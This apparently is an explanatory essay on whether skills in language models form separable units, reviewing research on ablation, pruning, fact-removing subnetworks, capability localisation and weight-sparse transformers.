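A part is *necessary* for a skill if the skill fails without it. A set of parts is *sufficient* if the skill still works when we switch off everything else. A part is *separable* if removing it harms only that skill. In this invented model, recognising the country and looking up the capital are both necessary for naming capitals, and together they are sufficient. Only the capital lookup is separable, because naming currencies also depends on recognising the country.

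So "naming capitals" as a whole would fail the test for a separate skill, even though each of its three parts is a clean module. The induction head may fail for the same reason.

Shared parts seem to be common in real models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model from Meta. All six circuits contained the same 14 whole MLP blocks and three attention heads. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, so the overlap depends partly on how large the components are.

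Ablations can mislead in other ways too. Removing a part may have no effect because the model has a backup. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) cites earlier work that found several neurons carrying the same fact. Some parts also make a skill worse. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026), removing a few attention heads from the small model SmolLM3 raised its arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5%.

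### Pruning a network down to one skill

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to turn general networks into small, specialised ones by pruning them, which means permanently deleting parts. They started with compositional parity, where a combined skill builds on simple ones. Each network learned two families of skills, both made up of three simple subtasks and their combination. The families used different input bits, so a network could in principle keep them on different neurons.

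The researchers wanted to keep one combined skill and remove the other. They scored each neuron by how much removing it changed the loss on the skill they wanted to keep, then deleted neurons starting with the lowest scores. Performance on that skill usually fell quickly, but another 1,000 training steps could often restore it. That is too few steps to learn the skill from scratch, so much of the mechanism must have survived.

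A little training could often bring back some of the unwanted skill too, even after pruning had deleted as many neurons as possible without losing the wanted one. Some neurons had high scores for subtasks in both families. The amount of entanglement varied a lot with the seed, and in some networks pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

They got better results by training the network a little more before pruning, on the wanted skill only, with a penalty called the group lasso:

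$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ contains the weights of one neuron. Suppose two neurons have weight vectors of length 3 and 4, for a total penalty of 7. A single neuron with a weight vector of length 5 has the same sum of squared weights, 25, but its penalty is only 5. The network can therefore lower the penalty by concentrating a skill on few neurons and shrinking the rest to zero. After 10,000 steps of training with this penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and could no longer recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. This shows that extra training can move a skill onto a few neurons of its own, but it tells us little about whether the skill was a separate unit before.

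Michaud and colleagues also compared pruning with two other ways to make a specialised network: training a small network from scratch, and distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. For recognising handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, pruning a larger digit classifier produced smaller networks than either alternative did with the same amount of training data.

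They pruned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to keep its skill at predicting Python code. Removing each neuron in turn to score it would have taken too long, so they estimated the scores from the gradient. Pruning raised the loss quickly, but further training on Python brought it back down. When a general model was already available, pruning and retraining it took much less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach the same loss at the same size. The group lasso helped less here than in the parity networks, and pruning and retraining without it seemed more efficient.

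It mattered little which parts of the model Michaud and colleagues deleted. One pruned model had lost half its neurons and a fifth of the dimensions that carry information between layers. By the time it returned to the original loss of about 1.3 nats, a model with the same proportions deleted at random had reached 1.301. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that they could find with their scores.

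I would be reluctant to draw strong conclusions from this result, because the scores were poor. For neurons, they correlated at 0.80 with the true effects of removal (on a logarithmic scale), but for the dimensions between layers the correlation was only 0.05. The scores also ignore whether a change in loss is good or bad, so a neuron that interferes with Python ranks as high as one that helps. Thousands of steps of retraining can rebuild skills as well as uncover them. The researchers didn't measure what the pruned language models could no longer do, so the experiment tests whether a skill can be kept, but not whether the others are gone.

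### Removing facts

Facts are a natural place to look for separable units. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for weights whose removal would make GPT-2 lose a small set of related facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant. They trained a mask, which switches each weight on or off, to remove as few weights as possible while making the model unable to predict the target facts and keeping its other predictions the same.

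The next table shows the average results for seven sets of 11 to 19 facts in the smallest GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 100 means the correct word typically gets a probability of about 1 in 100. The numbers in the headings are the perplexities before removal.

| Removed | Target facts (162) | Other facts (73) | Ordinary text (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% of weights, chosen by the mask | +591 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
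| 1.4% of weights, at random | +24 | +15 | +2 |
| 4.7% of neurons' weights, chosen by the mask | +716 | +22 | +4 |

Removing single weights was quite precise, but removing whole neurons also damaged other facts. The effect of the weight masks carried over to 20 new ways of phrasing the facts and partly survived retraining. When Bayazit and colleagues removed the facts behind a set of common-sense questions and then trained the model to answer such questions, it was still 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them than an intact model with the same training.

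However, the search didn't find a unique place where the facts are stored. When the researchers repeated it with another seed, on the same model and facts, the two masks shared only 3 to 4% of their combined weights. Two random masks of this size would share about 0.7%. For three of the fact sets, removing one mask's weights raised the perplexity by 379 on average. Removing the weights in at least one of three masks raised it by 1,984, and removing only those in all three raised it by 8.

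Nearly separate sets of weights can each be necessary if a fact depends on many small contributions. Suppose ten weights each add 1 to the right answer's score, and the model gives that answer only if the score is at least 9. Deleting any two of the weights makes the model wrong, but no particular pair stores the fact. The search also had a lot of freedom, because it could remove about 600,000 of the 42 million weights in the upper half of the network to break a dozen or so facts, which GPT-2 predicted without much confidence to begin with. A selective lesion is therefore weaker evidence for a module than it first appears.

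Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, applied a stricter version of the method to models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They looked for attention heads and neurons that were necessary, sufficient and separable for one fact in one question format. For example, asking "What is the capital of France?" directly is one format, and asking it as a multiple-choice question is another.

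They found such parts for every combination of fact and format they examined in detail. In OLMo-2-7B, an openly available model, removing the parts for countries' official languages lowered accuracy on the target by 29 to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. To test whether the parts were sufficient, they hid the country's name in the question and restored only the activations of those parts. This recovered 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy.

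So one fact may correspond to several quanta, one for each way of asking about it. But the search penalised any part that another format also needed. If the model had a shared store of facts, the search would have avoided it and picked out the parts that connect it to a particular format.

The order of learning is separate evidence. Elhelo and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that, in 47.9% of the cases they could test, a fact the model could retrieve in one format was one it couldn't retrieve in at least one other format it had mastered. But they counted a format as mastered once the model could retrieve 25% of the facts in it, which is a low threshold, and some of the remaining facts may just have been harder in that format.

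There is also some evidence for shared parts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a few neurons in early layers that each work as an access point to a single person or thing across many questions, although not every person or thing has such a neuron. In the Marie Curie example, we might then count one quantum or several depending on which layer we look at.

### Removing broader abilities

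Removing a small part of a model can destroy a broad ability. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B, chosen for their effect on school maths problems, lowered its score on those problems by about 41% and on plain arithmetic by about 60%. General ability fell by about 1%, and removing five random heads had little effect. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (2026) reports that removing 0.5% of the parameters from each of three models reduced their scores on a programming test to zero, although they still worked as language models. Removing the same number of comparable parameters did not reduce the scores to zero.

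These parts are necessary for the ability, but they may not contain all of it. Cutting a car's fuel line stops the car, though the fuel line is only one of the parts it needs to run. The programming score may also exaggerate the damage, since one wrong token usually makes a program fail.

Broad abilities seem to use partly different machinery. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tasks of the same kind, such as social or physical reasoning, share more components than tasks of different kinds. The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 small, which can't do most of the tasks. But a region for arithmetic would still contain many skills, and those skills could be entangled with each other even if the region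 were separate from language.

### Training a model to keep its skills apart

Researchers can train a model that has little opportunity to mix skills, rather than look for separate skills in ordinary models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

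They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task, replacing everything else with its average activation. Averaged over 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works in two steps:

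1. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks.
2. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark, and copies its type to the position where the string ends.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine, so even these components may also be used for other things. In circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues found that concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things, though less so than in dense models.

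Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current hardware and training methods don't suit them. Studying them can still help us understand dense models. In one sparse model, a circuit counts nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that it would make mistakes on very long lists. It did, and similar dense models made the same mistake.

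The pruning itself may be less trustworthy. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. It then tested the method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The real version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 parts.

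In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned it on sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite gender. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 81% on such sentences. Pruning had evidently assembled a new mechanism from the model's parts, so a sufficient circuit is not always one that the model uses. Drori replaced activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with their average, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits.

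### Shared skills or badly aligned ones

If removing one skill damages another, the two skills may not be separate units. Or they may be separate but lie along directions that don't match the neurons and heads we remove, as we would expect from superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and skill A raises both equally while skill B raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Deleting either neuron weakens both skills, but deleting the direction in which both neurons rise together removes A and leaves B unharmed. If A and B depended on the same direction, no choice of direction would separate them.

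Several results favour misalignment. Bayazit's masks worked better on weights than on neurons, which are coarser. In the parity networks, the same two skills were entangled with some seeds but not others, so the entanglement can't be a property of the skills. Sparse training also produces much smaller circuits for the same tasks.

Misalignment doesn't explain other results as easily. If it were the main problem, circuits built from features should be more specific than circuits built from neurons. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found preliminary evidence in another model, Gemma-2-2B, that circuits of sparse autoencoder features were no more specific to their tasks than circuits of neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora, Wu and colleagues, also reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as such features do. Neurons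 may be better aligned with skills than most people assumed, or autoencoders may not find the right directions either.

*SCALPEL* (2026) removed 24 abilities from a small Llama model, one at a time, with edits that can change any combination of neurons. This worked reasonably well for many of them, but trying to remove "language generation" lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 78% and raised the model's perplexity on general text from 11 to 51. Language generation does seem to share parts of the model with other abilities, but nobody would expect such a broad ability to be a single quantum.

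Even if we found the right directions, and so knew exactly what a model represents, we might be unable to cut one computation cleanly out of it. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, the weights between features would still overlap, because all features pass through the same limited number of dimensions.

A search designed to break particular predictions can find a way to break them, as the nonsense task and the non-overlapping masks suggest. A fairer way to tell the two explanations apart is to decompose the weights without reference to any skill, group the components using one set of texts, and remove one group. If skills are separate, the loss should rise on new texts that require the removed skill and hardly anywhere else. A little retraining shouldn't restore the skill, and a decomposition with another seed should find the same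 group. If removing a group damages the same unrelated skills under every reasonable decomposition, those skills probably share a mechanism.

The parity networks would be a good first test. Their two families of skills use different bits, and researchers already know which seeds produced entangled networks. If a method like VPD could separate the families in those networks, the entanglement would be a matter of alignment. A language model would be a harder test, because we don't know beforehand which of its skills should be separate.
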